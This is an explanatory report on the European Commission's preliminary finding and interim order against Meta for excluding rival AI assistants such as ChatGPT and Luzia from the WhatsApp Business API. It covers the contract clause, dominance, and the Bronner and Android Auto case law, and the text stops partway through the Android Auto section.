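# The European Commission's preliminary finding against Meta over AI assistants' access to WhatsApp

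## What did the Commission find in February 2026, and what kind of finding was it?

On 9 February 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive body and competition enforcer, told the US technology company Meta that it had probably broken EU competition law. Meta had barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from its messaging app, WhatsApp, while keeping its own, Meta AI, in place. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT or Spain's Luzia, are chatbots that answer questions and do tasks on any subject, unlike a company's customer-service bot. The Commission's case number is AT.41034.

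The finding was preliminary. The Commission issued it in a Statement of Objections, which sets out its case so that a company can reply before any decision. The Commission also announced that it intended to impose interim measures, a temporary order that would apply while it continued investigating. It issued that order on 9 June 2026.

Businesses reach WhatsApp users through the WhatsApp Business API, which connects their systems to the app. A travel agent can use it to answer customers, and AI companies had used it to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. Luzia became available there in April 2023 and ChatGPT in December 2024 (Schrepel, 2026, *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*). On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the API's contract, the Business Solution Terms, to bar companies from using it when AI was the main service they offered. The change applied to new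 assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. After that date, Meta AI was the only assistant left on WhatsApp.

### The three preliminary findings

In its press release of 9 February, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026), the European Commission said Meta is likely to be dominant in the market for consumer communication applications in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU's member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), mainly because of WhatsApp. The Commission gave no starting date for Meta's dominance in February. In June, it gave the date as "at least January 2023", well before the new terms, in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

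The Commission also found that Meta is likely to be abusing this position by refusing other businesses, including AI companies, access to WhatsApp. It gave only one sentence of public reasoning for this, saying that WhatsApp is an important entry point for assistants to reach consumers. Calling WhatsApp "important" does not rule out other routes to the same people, such as an assistant's own app or website, and Meta has argued that assistants do not need WhatsApp at all.

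Finally, the Commission saw an urgent need for protection. It feared that Meta's conduct would make it harder for AI companies to enter the market or grow, and would permanently marginalize smaller ones. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, explained the urgency by saying that AI markets develop quickly and enforcement must keep pace.

Meta is probably dominant in messaging, where it has WhatsApp and Messenger. The Commission wants to protect competition among AI assistants, a market in which it did not call Meta dominant. Its theory is that Meta uses its strength in messaging to get ahead in AI assistants by keeping every assistant but its own off WhatsApp. The case therefore does not depend on Meta AI being the leading assistant, or even a popular one, but it does depend on access to WhatsApp mattering to the companies that are shut out.

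In February, outsiders could not easily judge how much evidence the Commission had for its preliminary findings. The press release does not give market shares, user numbers or the number of people who had used rival assistants on WhatsApp. The Commission does not usually publish a Statement of Objections, and its full reasoning became public only on 20 October 2026, when it released the text of the June order.

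### What Article 102 forbids

The legal basis is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position in a way that may affect trade between member states. Article 54 of the EEA Agreement contains the same prohibition for the European Economic Area.

A company has a dominant position when its market power lets it act largely independently of competitors and customers. This is lawful in itself. A company may become dominant because people like its product, and it may keep competing hard. But a dominant company has special duties, and some conduct that would be harmless from a small company is unlawful from a dominant one. For example, a messaging app with few users could close its business interface to any company it chose without raising a concern under Article 102, since the companies it turned away would lose little.

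The Commission therefore has to establish both dominance and abuse. Abuse is often harder to establish, especially when the alleged abuse is a refusal of access, because even dominant companies are normally free to choose whom they deal with. In this case, it helps the Commission that Meta had allowed the assistants on WhatsApp before excluding them.

### The opening of proceedings in December 2025

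The February document came from an investigation that the Commission had formally opened on 4 December 2025, after complaints from AI companies. GDN Online lists The Interaction Company of California (which makes an assistant called Poke), the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. There must have been at least one more complainant by June, since Ribera said then that half of them were American.

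The European Commission's *Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta's new policy* (2025) raised the concern that the new terms might prevent AI companies from offering their services through WhatsApp in the EEA. The ban was then six weeks away for assistants already on the app. By 9 February it had been in force for 25 days, and the Commission had changed its wording from "may" to "likely". Ribera had already said in December that the Commission would look at whether it needed to step in early to prevent irreparable harm.

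Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission and the national authorities enforce Article 102, opening proceedings removes the national authorities' power to apply EU competition rules to the same conduct. National courts must also avoid rulings that would conflict with a decision the Commission is contemplating.

The proceedings and the Statement of Objections covered the whole EEA except Italy. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was already considering interim measures against Meta over the same terms, and the Commission left the country out to avoid an overlap. Including Italy would have removed the AGCM's power to apply Article 102 there in the middle of its own case. The AGCM imposed interim measures later in December 2025. On 15 April 2026, the Commission extended its investigation to Italy in cooperation with the AGCM.

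### What a Statement of Objections does

A Statement of Objections, like a charge sheet, tells the company what the Commission thinks it did and why that appears unlawful. Unlike a prosecutor, the Commission decides the case itself after hearing the company's reply. The courts become involved only if the company appeals.

At this stage, Meta could examine the documents in the Commission's file, reply in writing, and ask for an oral hearing before officials from the Commission and the national competition authorities. It replied in writing on 2 March 2026. The hearing took place on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

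The document also limits the Commission, which may base a decision only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer. The February objections were about a ban. On 4 March, two days after its reply, Meta lifted the ban and announced a fee for AI assistants instead. The Commission therefore announced a Supplementary Statement of Objections in *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, published on 15 April. The supplementary statement set out the Commission's preliminary view that the fee shut rivals out just as the ban had, and gave Meta a new right to reply.

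In June the Commission upheld its February findings, still provisionally. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's arguments that access to WhatsApp was unnecessary, that technical pressures justified the exclusion and that the fee had restored real access. This is some evidence that the findings withstood Meta's reply, but the same institution made both assessments. Meta has appealed to the General Court, the EU court that hears challenges to Commission decisions, which will be the first outside body to review the findings.

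### Two procedures in one case

Two procedures run under the same case number and are easy to confuse in news reports. In the main investigation, the Commission has to prove that Meta broke Article 102. If it succeeds, it can prohibit the conduct permanently and impose a fine. The law sets no deadline. A study for the Commission's competition department, cited in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*, found that such investigations last almost four years on average. Some take much longer. The Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in 2010 and reached a decision seven years later, and the court proceedings ended only in 2024.

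The interim measures procedure exists because a market can change beyond repair during a full investigation. The Commission needs to show only an infringement "at first sight", meaning a probable one, and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In return, it can only order measures that preserve or restore a situation until the main investigation ends. The Statement of Objections of 9 February belonged to this faster procedure. It was meant to justify a temporary order and left the final verdict on Meta's conduct for later.

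The two procedures can end differently. The Commission could order Meta to keep WhatsApp open for years and then conclude, after reviewing all the evidence, that the ban was lawful. It could also close the case without ruling either way, which is roughly what happened the only other time it ordered interim measures under Regulation 1/2003, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. According to PPC Land, that case ended about a year after it opened, when Broadcom promised to suspend the disputed contract clauses for seven years.

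### What the finding left undone

On 9 February, the Commission did not fine Meta, order it to do anything, or decide that it had broken the law. The ban stayed in force in the countries that the document covered. The Commission said that the document did not prejudge the outcome of the investigation, and that even an order for interim measures would not.

Some of the coverage was less careful. SpaceDaily described Meta's dominance as "likely" but dropped the word when describing the abuse, which made the Commission appear to accuse Meta outright. The distinction also mattered politically. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hit by EU Warning to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026), the warning could lead to further tension with the Trump administration over how the EU regulates American technology companies.

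Still, the document probably influenced Meta, which dropped the outright ban less than four weeks after receiving it. Ribera later presented the new policy as a response to the document. But Meta also faced interim orders over the same terms in Italy and Brazil when it dropped the ban, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Timeline

Most of the dates below come from the Commission's press releases. The dates of the first Italian step and the oral hearing, and the month of the Brazilian order, come from PPC Land. The month of the appeal comes from Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta on the appeal. Ferrari and Hirst (2026) reported the challenge on 17 August in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*.

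The sources disagree about the date of the Statement of Objections. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) gives it as 6 March, and The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026) repeats that date. This must be a slip, because the Commission announced the document on 9 February and confirmed that date in April. Ribera also says Meta announced the fee after receiving the document, but the fee dates from 4 March, two days before the date she gives.

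- 15 October 2025: Meta announces the new Business Solution Terms, which apply immediately to AI companies new to WhatsApp.
- 25 November 2025: The AGCM widens an existing Italian investigation of Meta and starts proceedings for interim measures.
- 4 December 2025: The Commission opens formal proceedings for the EEA except Italy.
- December 2025: The AGCM imposes interim measures in Italy.
- 15 January 2026: The new terms take effect for assistants already on WhatsApp, and only Meta AI remains.
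- January 2026: CADE, Brazil's competition authority, imposes interim measures there.
- 9 February 2026: The Commission sends Meta the Statement of Objections.
- 2 March 2026: Meta replies in writing.
- 4 March 2026: Meta lifts the ban and introduces a fee for general-purpose AI assistants.
- 15 April 2026: The Commission sends a Supplementary Statement of Objections about the fee and extends its investigation to Italy.
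- 5 May 2026: Meta and the Commission meet at the oral hearing.
- 9 June 2026: The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025.
- August 2026: Meta appeals to the General Court.
- 20 October 2026: The Commission publishes the full text of the June order, with the main investigation still open.

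## What did Meta change in WhatsApp's business terms, and which services were shut out?

Until October 2025, a company could offer an AI assistant on WhatsApp much as a hotel could offer customer service there. It opened a business account, connected its computers to the WhatsApp Business API and answered whoever wrote to it. According to the European Commission, WhatsApp's business terms did not limit general-purpose assistants then.

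### How an outside assistant works on WhatsApp

An outside assistant appears in WhatsApp as a contact with a phone number. Under Meta's general terms for business customers, *Meta Terms for WhatsApp Business* (Meta, 2025), the provider creates a WhatsApp business account, links it to an account in Meta's Business Manager, and runs software that exchanges messages with WhatsApp through the API. The provider handles payments and message templates in Business Manager. The AI model itself runs on computers that the provider owns or rents.

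Suppose someone wants to ask ChatGPT for a recipe:

1. The user adds ChatGPT's number as a contact and types the question, as in a chat with a friend.
2. WhatsApp delivers the message to OpenAI's business account, and the API passes it to OpenAI's server.
3. The server gives the text to a language model, usually with the earlier messages in the chat so that the model can follow the conversation.
4. The model writes an answer.
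5. The server sends the answer back through the API, and it appears in the chat as a service message.

Meta carries the messages in both directions but does not run the model. An airline's customer-service bot can work the same way, with a language model writing the replies. The API does not distinguish a recipe from a question about lost luggage, so a rule that admits the airline and excludes ChatGPT has to depend on what each service is for.

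### Message types and what they cost

A service message is a free-form reply to a user who has written to the business. A template message has a fixed form that WhatsApp has approved in advance, such as a delivery notice or an advertisement. Under WhatsApp's messaging policy, a business can send service messages only within 24 hours of the user's latest message. At any other time, including when it starts a conversation, it can send only templates.

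These rules suit an assistant that mainly answers questions, because each message from the user reopens the reply window. They are less suitable when the assistant has to write first, for example to deliver a reminder on Friday that the user requested on Monday. The provider would need a template for that message and would normally have to pay to send it.

The prices in force just before the ban appear in Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*:

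| Message | When a business could send it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Service message | Within 24 hours of the user's last message | Free |
| Utility template, such as an order update | At any time | Free within the 24-hour window, otherwise charged |
| Authentication template, such as a login code | At any time | Charged |
| Marketing template | At any time | Charged |

The rates for templates depended on the user's country and, for utility and authentication messages, on how many the business sent. The one general exception applied when a user arrived through certain advertisements or a button on a Facebook page and the business replied within a day. Every message to that user was then free for the next 72 hours.

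Meta gives the example of a shop that sends a customer four messages and pays for two. The shop pays for an advertisement that starts the conversation and for an order update sent after the reply window has closed. Answering the customer's question and confirming the order are free because the shop does both within the window. An assistant that only answered questions could therefore write to the same person hundreds of times a month without owing Meta anything for the messages.

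The "free access" that the Commission later ordered Meta to restore was less than a year old when Meta announced the ban. Meta made service conversations free for all businesses on 1 November 2024, a month before ChatGPT arrived on WhatsApp but 19 months after Luzia did. In July 2025 it began charging by the message instead of by the conversation, but kept service messages free. It resumed charging ordinary businesses for service messages on 1 October 2026, months after it had introduced a separate fee for AI assistants.

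The old prices also suggest a commercial motive for treating the two kinds of bot differently. An airline also pays Meta to send its customers notices and advertisements, whereas an assistant's users generate many messages and little or no income. Meta's stated reasons for the ban are technical, mainly the strain that chatbots put on its systems.

### The clause of 15 October 2025

Meta added a clause headed "AI Providers" to the Business Solution Terms. The Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM, 2025) reproduced the clause word for word when it widened its own investigation that November. The clause is a single long sentence that defines a group of companies and restricts what they may do.

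The clause defines AI Providers as "providers and developers of artificial intelligence or machine learning technologies". It lists large language models, generative AI platforms and general-purpose AI assistants as examples, and adds similar technologies "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". The definition is broad enough to cover OpenAI, a two-person start-up with a chatbot and, read literally, a bank that develops its own fraud-detection software.

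But the terms bar an AI Provider from offering its AI technology through the business service only when that technology is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" available to the user. The ban applies "whether directly or indirectly", so a provider probably cannot avoid it by using one of the intermediaries that connect other businesses to the API.

How the clause applies depends almost entirely on the word "primary", which it does not define. It sets no threshold, such as a share of messages, and lists no permitted uses. Meta again decides in its sole discretion. A company with an unusual service could not tell from the contract alone whether it was allowed to stay.

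The clause also covers more than general-purpose assistants, the services at the center of the Commission's case. Under the October wording, Meta could have excluded a WhatsApp tutor that uses a language model to teach Spanish and does nothing else. Users come to such a tutor for the AI's lessons, so the AI is arguably its primary function.

### An airline's bot and ChatGPT

Businesses can still use AI on WhatsApp if it is incidental to what they sell. An airline, for example, can keep a bot that helps passengers change bookings or find suitcases, even if the bot runs on a powerful language model. The Commission read the policy this way when it opened its investigation. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025) reported that businesses could still use AI for support functions such as automated customer service. Techzine's *EU Commission targets Meta's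 blockade of rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp* likewise gives the bots of airlines and hotel chains as examples of permitted services.

The ban covers ChatGPT because OpenAI develops language models, which clearly makes it an AI Provider, and because the AI is the whole service. People write to ChatGPT for the model's answers. The ban applies even if a user asks only about flights.

The same model could power both services. If an airline pays OpenAI for a model to write its customer-service replies, the clause appears to allow it, since the AI is still incidental to the airline's business. OpenAI could still supply technology to companies on WhatsApp, but it could not offer WhatsApp's users its own assistant.

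Other services fall in between. A travel agency might start with a bot that answers questions about bookings, then let it plan trips, translate menus and help with anything else a traveler asks. Customers may eventually come more for the assistant than for the bookings. The contract lets Meta, which has its own assistant to promote, decide when that has happened.

### Two starting dates

The ban took effect for newcomers on 15 October 2025, so a start-up already building an assistant for WhatsApp could no longer launch it there. The AGCM stressed this point because companies entering a young market immediately lost a way to reach customers.

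Assistants already on WhatsApp had three months, until 15 January 2026, to move elsewhere, which is a fairly short time for an established service. Meta promises businesses at least six months' notice when it changes how it prices WhatsApp messages, as it did when it moved to charging by the message.

The contract gave the excluded companies little protection. Its general terms allow Meta to end any business customer's agreement on 30 days' written notice, "for any or no reason", followed by a wind-down period of up to three months. Meta can also change the terms after notifying customers, who accept the change by continuing to use the service. This helps explain why the companies turned to competition authorities, since Article 102 can restrict how a dominant company uses its contractual rights.

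Meta has since added an exception to the ban. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) explains that, under terms updated on 15 January 2026, AI Providers may offer general-purpose assistants only where the law requires Meta to let them. The exception depends on the country the user is in, so a provider must still turn away users in countries where no authority has intervened.

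### Meta AI's place in WhatsApp

Meta AI does not need the API because Meta has built it into WhatsApp and can send users' questions straight to its own model. The contract for business customers, with its templates and 24-hour window, therefore does not apply to Meta AI. The AI Providers clause does not apply either, although Meta AI is the kind of service it describes.

Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries in March 2025. The AGCM described how the assistant appeared in the app when it opened its original investigation that July. Users did not have to install or request it. Tapping a color-changing circle on WhatsApp's main screen opened a chat with Meta AI. The search bar showed the prompt "Ask Meta AI" and suggested questions, and people could also use the assistant in group chats. There was no apparent way to remove the icon or the search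 feature.

The AGCM noted that by November Meta had also added a second "Ask" button in the search bar and an option to ask Meta AI about a message when forwarding it. An outside assistant on the API has no comparable features. It appears in the list of chats like any other contact, and the user has to open that chat to use it.

Rivals were therefore at a disadvantage even before the ban. To use ChatGPT on WhatsApp, a person had to know it was available there and add it as a contact, and the Meta AI icon stayed on the screen afterward. Restoring API access returns rivals to this position but does not give them a place in the search bar or on the main screen.

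### The services that lost access

According to the AGCM, Meta confirmed at a hearing on 22 October 2025, a week after the change, that the new terms would remove other companies' assistants. In TechBriefly's *EU charges Meta with antitrust violations over WhatsApp AI restrictions* (2026), a spokesperson defended the terms by saying that WhatsApp had never meant the API to be a way of distributing chatbots.

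The best-known service affected was ChatGPT. OpenAI soon confirmed that the chatbot's WhatsApp contact would stop working after 15 January 2026, 9to5Mac reported. Perplexity, which makes an AI search assistant, had not yet said what it would do, but its assistant was also available on Telegram and X. Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant was on WhatsApp too, was among the companies that lost access to the app's users on 15 January, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026).

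The new terms also affected several smaller companies. The AGCM cited Factoría Elcano, the Spanish company that owns Luzia, as an example of a small new entrant, in contrast to Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies behind Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to CADE in Brazil. They accused Meta of a strategy of "embrace, extend, and extinguish", meaning that it welcomed developers to WhatsApp and then shut them out once it had its own product. The dates are consistent with this, since Luzia was on WhatsApp almost two years before Meta AI reached European users, but they do not show that Meta planned the exclusion when it let the developers in.

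Poke, from The Interaction Company of California, was the most vocal in Europe. Marvin von Hagen, the company's co-founder and chief executive, said in December 2025 that the policy would deprive millions of European consumers of new assistants (GDN Online). After Italy ordered Meta to suspend the terms there, he called on Meta to do so worldwide and on the Commission to follow Italy's example. Poke announced its return to WhatsApp in Europe two days after the Commission's June 2026 order (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action against Meta*).

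Losing WhatsApp did not affect all these companies equally. Microsoft could promote Copilot through its other products, and ChatGPT was already famous. A small company might depend much more on an app that its customers opened every day. One of the main factual disputes in the case is how many people used the assistants through WhatsApp and how easily they could switch to another way of reaching them.

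### Who complained to the Commission

Besides The Interaction Company and Agentik, press reports mention a Spanish complainant, which Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, does not name. Luzia would fit the description, but its only confirmed complaint is the one in Brazil.

Ribera's remarks in June point to at least one more American complainant. It could be OpenAI, which spoke to the AGCM at a hearing on 20 October 2025, five days after Meta changed the terms. But a company can give evidence to an authority without filing a complaint, and the Commission has not named the complainants in its press releases.

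## Is WhatsApp dominant, and do AI assistants need it to reach users?

The Commission's case depends on WhatsApp being dominant in messaging and on rival assistants being harmed by losing access to it. The argument for dominance looks fairly strong, although the Commission's press releases contain no figures for it. It is harder to tell how much the assistants needed WhatsApp, and the best usage figure, which is for ChatGPT, favors Meta.

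### The market for consumer communication apps

Dominance is assessed within a particular market, so the Commission had to decide which products compete with WhatsApp. It chose consumer communication apps across the EEA, which include Meta's other messaging app, Messenger. The June press release does not list the rival apps, but Telegram and Signal are obvious candidates.

Regulators often define a market by asking what customers would switch to if the price rose slightly. That test works badly for a free app, so they can ask instead what users would do if its quality fell, for example if WhatsApp filled its list of chats with advertisements. If many people would then move their conversations to Telegram, the two apps compete. Email also carries messages, but it belongs in a different market if hardly anyone would move to it. WhatsApp would look less powerful in a market that included email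 and text messages.

The Commission already used this definition in 2014, when it cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. The AGCM also alleges that WhatsApp is dominant in "consumer communications apps", according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*.

The market consists of apps that people use to message each other. It matters to a dispute about companies messaging those people because businesses follow their customers to the apps they use. A company that wants to answer customers inside WhatsApp needs Meta's permission, however many other messaging apps there are.

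### The evidence of dominance

EU courts usually treat a market share of 50% or more, held for some time, as evidence of dominance. The Commission gave no share for WhatsApp when it announced the June order. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, lists as evidence of dominance WhatsApp's large European user base, network effects, the difficulty of switching and the barriers facing new apps.

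A messaging app becomes more useful as more people join it, which is called a network effect. Suppose the parents of a school class organize everything on WhatsApp. A parent who prefers Signal can easily install it, but she cannot make the others switch, so she keeps WhatsApp too. A new messaging app has the same problem with every family, sports team and office, so it may fail to attract users even if it is better than WhatsApp.

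The available user numbers for WhatsApp are rough. LexisNexis gives more than three billion, which must be worldwide, and Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals* gives 120 million for Europe. That would be only about a quarter of the EEA's population, which seems low for a dominant messaging app. Calculating WhatsApp's market share would also require figures for its competitors.

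Even a share of users can make a little-used app look like a serious competitor, because many people have several messaging apps. If ten people all use WhatsApp and six of them also use Telegram, WhatsApp reaches 100% of them and Telegram 60%. But if the ten send 90% of their messages on WhatsApp, Telegram carries at most 10%.

Meta can cite the Commission's own reasoning from 2014. The Commission cleared the WhatsApp purchase partly because people could easily switch between messaging apps or use several at once, which it thought limited network effects. But if WhatsApp has been dominant since at least January 2023, as the Commission now believes, using several apps has not weakened it much, because people can install Signal and still need WhatsApp.

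### Why January 2023?

The Commission did not explain the date in its June press release. Schrepel, citing the full decision, says the API opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, which does not match the Commission's date. The date falls shortly before Luzia joined WhatsApp. Copilot followed in the autumn of 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. On the Commission's dating, Meta was already dominant when each of these assistants joined WhatsApp and was still dominant when it shut them out.

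The date may also simply reflect the years for which the Commission collected data. "At least" allows for an earlier start. To judge the ban, the Commission mainly needs to show that Meta was dominant from October 2025, but a longer period of dominance helps show that a competitor could not soon reverse WhatsApp's position.

### The leading assistants

The Commission describes general-purpose AI assistants as a growing market in which smaller companies and new entrants can still challenge large incumbents. It did not rank the assistants in its June press release. The companies' own counts from 2025, the year of the ban, give a rough idea:

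| Assistant | Users worldwide | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 800 million a week | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, October 2025 |
| Gemini | 650 million a month | Google, October 2025 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, May 2025 |

ChatGPT was probably the leading AI assistant. Meta's user count is larger, but it covers a month instead of a week and includes people who used Meta AI inside Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp, so someone who tapped the Meta AI circle once in a month would presumably count. In April 2026 the European Commission noted that Meta had also recently bought a similar product, Manus AI, though the June press release mentions only Meta AI.

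Meta AI's billion users also suggest that an assistant can reach people very quickly through apps they already have. However, this is weaker evidence about reaching people through the API, because only Meta's assistant has the AI button and search bar, as Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* points out.

### What WhatsApp offers an assistant

By June the Commission was calling WhatsApp a "key" entry point instead of an "important" one, and Ribera spoke of a "key access route to users in Europe". Neither her remarks nor the June press release explains why in much detail.

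The most plausible reason is convenience. A person can try an assistant on WhatsApp without installing or learning another app. The assistant then stays in their list of chats, alongside friends and family, where they will see it again. Someone who would never open a separate AI app might still ask a question there.

But the API does little to help people discover an assistant, so the maker of an assistant like Luzia still has to advertise or rely on recommendations. Recommendations may be easier on WhatsApp, where a user can forward the contact to a friend, who can start using the assistant at once. Overall, the API seems more useful for turning interested people into regular users than for finding them.

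### Meta's argument about other routes

Meta says the Commission wrongly assumes that the API is "a key distribution channel for these chatbots" (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). Law360 reports that Meta, in its reply to the February charges, listed app stores, operating systems, devices, websites and partnerships as other ways for people to get AI assistants.

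ChatGPT's history supports Meta's position. It started as a website in November 2022, added mobile apps the next year, and became the best-known assistant in the world before it joined WhatsApp. Almost any developer can launch a website or, subject to the stores' rules, publish an app. A company shut out of WhatsApp can therefore still offer the same assistant to the same people.

An unknown assistant still has to persuade people to download it, and in an app store it appears beside ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT could attract users through its own website because it was new and astonishing in 2022. A start-up offering a fairly similar product in 2026 may find this much harder, so ChatGPT's success does not prove that later entrants can repeat it.

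Devices and operating systems are less open. They belong to a few large companies, some of which, such as Google and Microsoft, have their own assistants to promote. A small provider needs their cooperation just as it needs Meta's. The Commission has set binding measures for Google concerning AI assistants on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. This suggests the Commission did not think Android was open enough to rival assistants. But if those measures work, they will make WhatsApp less important, and Meta could reasonably ask the Commission to take that into account in the main investigation.

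Partnerships have a similar limitation. A phone company may want to advertise that its customers get ChatGPT or Perplexity, but it has less to gain from offering an assistant they have not heard of.

Other messaging apps are closer substitutes. Perplexity's assistant was also on Telegram, where people could use it in much the same way. Switching is easy for someone who already uses both apps, but someone who has only WhatsApp must install Telegram and then remember to open an app in which they may have no friends. The network effects that protect WhatsApp from other messaging apps therefore also make those apps less useful to an assistant excluded from WhatsApp.

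The Commission rejected Meta's argument partly on legal grounds. According to Schrepel, it decided that access "does not need to be indispensable" and asked whether Meta's conduct was capable of excluding competitors. Under this test, Meta can lose even if assistants have other routes to users. Steptoe, writing before the decision was published, expected the main investigation to depend on whether access was indispensable or merely attractive. Meta's list of other routes would matter much more under that stricter test.

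### How much did ChatGPT depend on WhatsApp?

OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp, according to Kirkwood. ChatGPT had been available there for less than a year when Meta announced the ban.

The 50 million people OpenAI counted on WhatsApp equal about 6% of the 800 million weekly users Altman announced the same autumn. The true share was probably lower. If OpenAI counted everyone who had ever tried ChatGPT on WhatsApp, fewer than 50 million used it there each week. Some of them presumably also had the ChatGPT app, so OpenAI would not have lost them when its WhatsApp contact stopped working.

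The 50 million were also less than 2% of WhatsApp's three billion users, even though the assistant was the most famous one, was free, and was available in an app that people opened every day.

These figures suggest that WhatsApp was useful to ChatGPT but that ChatGPT didn't depend on it. However, the figures are worldwide, and the share could be higher or lower in the EEA, which is the area the Commission's case covers. They also show only who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp before the ban. The number of those users who moved to ChatGPT's app or website after 15 January 2026 would be better evidence. If nearly all of them moved, Meta is right that the other routes are good substitutes, but WhatsApp mattered more than 6% suggests if most of them stopped using ChatGPT or switched to Meta AI.

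### Small providers

The ChatGPT figures are weak evidence about Luzia, Poke or Agentik. To judge whether those assistants need WhatsApp, we would have to know how many of their users came through it and how many would follow them elsewhere. The Commission's press releases give no user numbers for any of the three.

The ban could hurt a small company much more than a large one, even if the same share of WhatsApp users follow each to its own app. Suppose a start-up has 500,000 users, 400,000 of whom use it only on WhatsApp. If half of those move to its app, the start-up loses 200,000 people, or 40% of its users, and may have to lay off staff. If ChatGPT also loses half of its 50 million WhatsApp users, it loses about 3% of its total.

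The complainants named so far in the EU and Brazil are all small companies, which is weak, indirect evidence that small providers depended more on WhatsApp than large ones did. A large company can object to a policy without complaining publicly, and a small one may complain because it wants a free and convenient channel, even if it could survive without it.

Losing users may also make an assistant harder to improve. Wolters Kluwer's article on tying suggests that Meta could benefit from increasing returns to scale, meaning that an assistant gains an advantage as more people use it. With more conversations, developers can learn more about what people want and where the answers go wrong. A small company that loses WhatsApp would have fewer conversations to learn from, while Meta would keep learning from people's use of Meta AI in the same app.

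If WhatsApp matters mainly to small providers, ChatGPT's 6% does not defeat the Commission's case. In June, the Commission said it wanted smaller companies and new entrants to be able to challenge the incumbents. A ban could barely affect ChatGPT and still remove the companies that might have challenged it later. In that case, OpenAI and Google would also benefit from Meta's policy, since they would face fewer new competitors.

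However, the Commission would then have to explain why losing those companies would harm competition as a whole, because competition law does not guarantee each competitor's survival. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would compete just as hard without Luzia and Poke, consumers might lose little. The Commission needs some reason to think that at least a few small providers could grow, or that they offer something the large ones do not. Ribera said in June that Europe has about 6,700 AI start-ups, but that figure is not much help here because most of them probably do not make general-purpose assistants.

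A provider's size also affects whether it should get access. The June order covers every general-purpose assistant, including ChatGPT. Meta complained that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection is reasonable if the aim is to protect companies that cannot reach people in other ways, because OpenAI plainly can.

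An order for small providers only would require the Commission to choose a size limit, and a successful start-up could lose its access just as it became a serious competitor to Meta AI. People who preferred ChatGPT would still be unable to use it on WhatsApp. Ribera gave users' freedom to choose an assistant as a separate reason for the order, and that reason applies even if OpenAI has little need for WhatsApp.

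## When must a dominant company let rivals use its platform?

A dominant company is usually free to choose whom it deals with. Two judgments of the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the relevant limits on that freedom. Under *Bronner* (1998), Meta would probably win, because AI assistants can reach people without WhatsApp. *Android Auto* (2025) removes the hardest part of the *Bronner* test when a company built its platform for others to use. The Commission followed *Android Auto*, so its preliminary finding depends largely on whether that judgment applies to WhatsApp.

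### A newspaper and its rival's delivery service

The strict test comes from the European Court of Justice's *Oscar Bronner* (1998), a dispute between two Austrian newspaper publishers. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, which had 3.6% of the country's daily newspaper circulation in 1994, while Mediaprint's two papers had 46.8%. Mediaprint also ran Austria's only nationwide home-delivery service, which took papers to subscribers early in the morning. Bronner offered reasonable payment to use the service, because the post usually came late in the morning and *Der Standard* had too few subscribers to support its own delivery service.

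The Court held that a refusal like Mediaprint's could be an abuse only if it met three conditions:

- The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
- There was no objective justification for it.
- The service was indispensable to that company's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner's case failed because the delivery service was not indispensable. Publishers could instead send papers by post or sell them in shops and kiosks, even if these methods worked less well for some papers. The Court also saw nothing that would make it impossible, or even unreasonably difficult, for other publishers to set up a second nationwide service, alone or together.

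Bronner had argued that *Der Standard* was too small to make a second service profitable. The Court replied that he would have to show, at the very least, that a second service would not be viable for papers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's. Indispensability is so hard to prove because a small company has to show that even a competitor the size of the dominant company could not build an alternative.

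The test is strict because an order to deal with a competitor interferes with a company's property and its freedom of contract. Such orders can also discourage investment, because a dominant company has less reason to build something if competitors can demand to use it, and the competitors have less reason to build their own.

### An app for charging electric cars

Google's Android Auto shows apps from a driver's phone on the car's screen. In 2018 the Italian company Enel X launched JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google replied that media and messaging apps were the only compatible apps from other companies. It had made templates, ready-made designs for adapting an app to the car's screen, only for those categories. When Enel X asked again, Google refused, citing safety and the resources needed for a new template.

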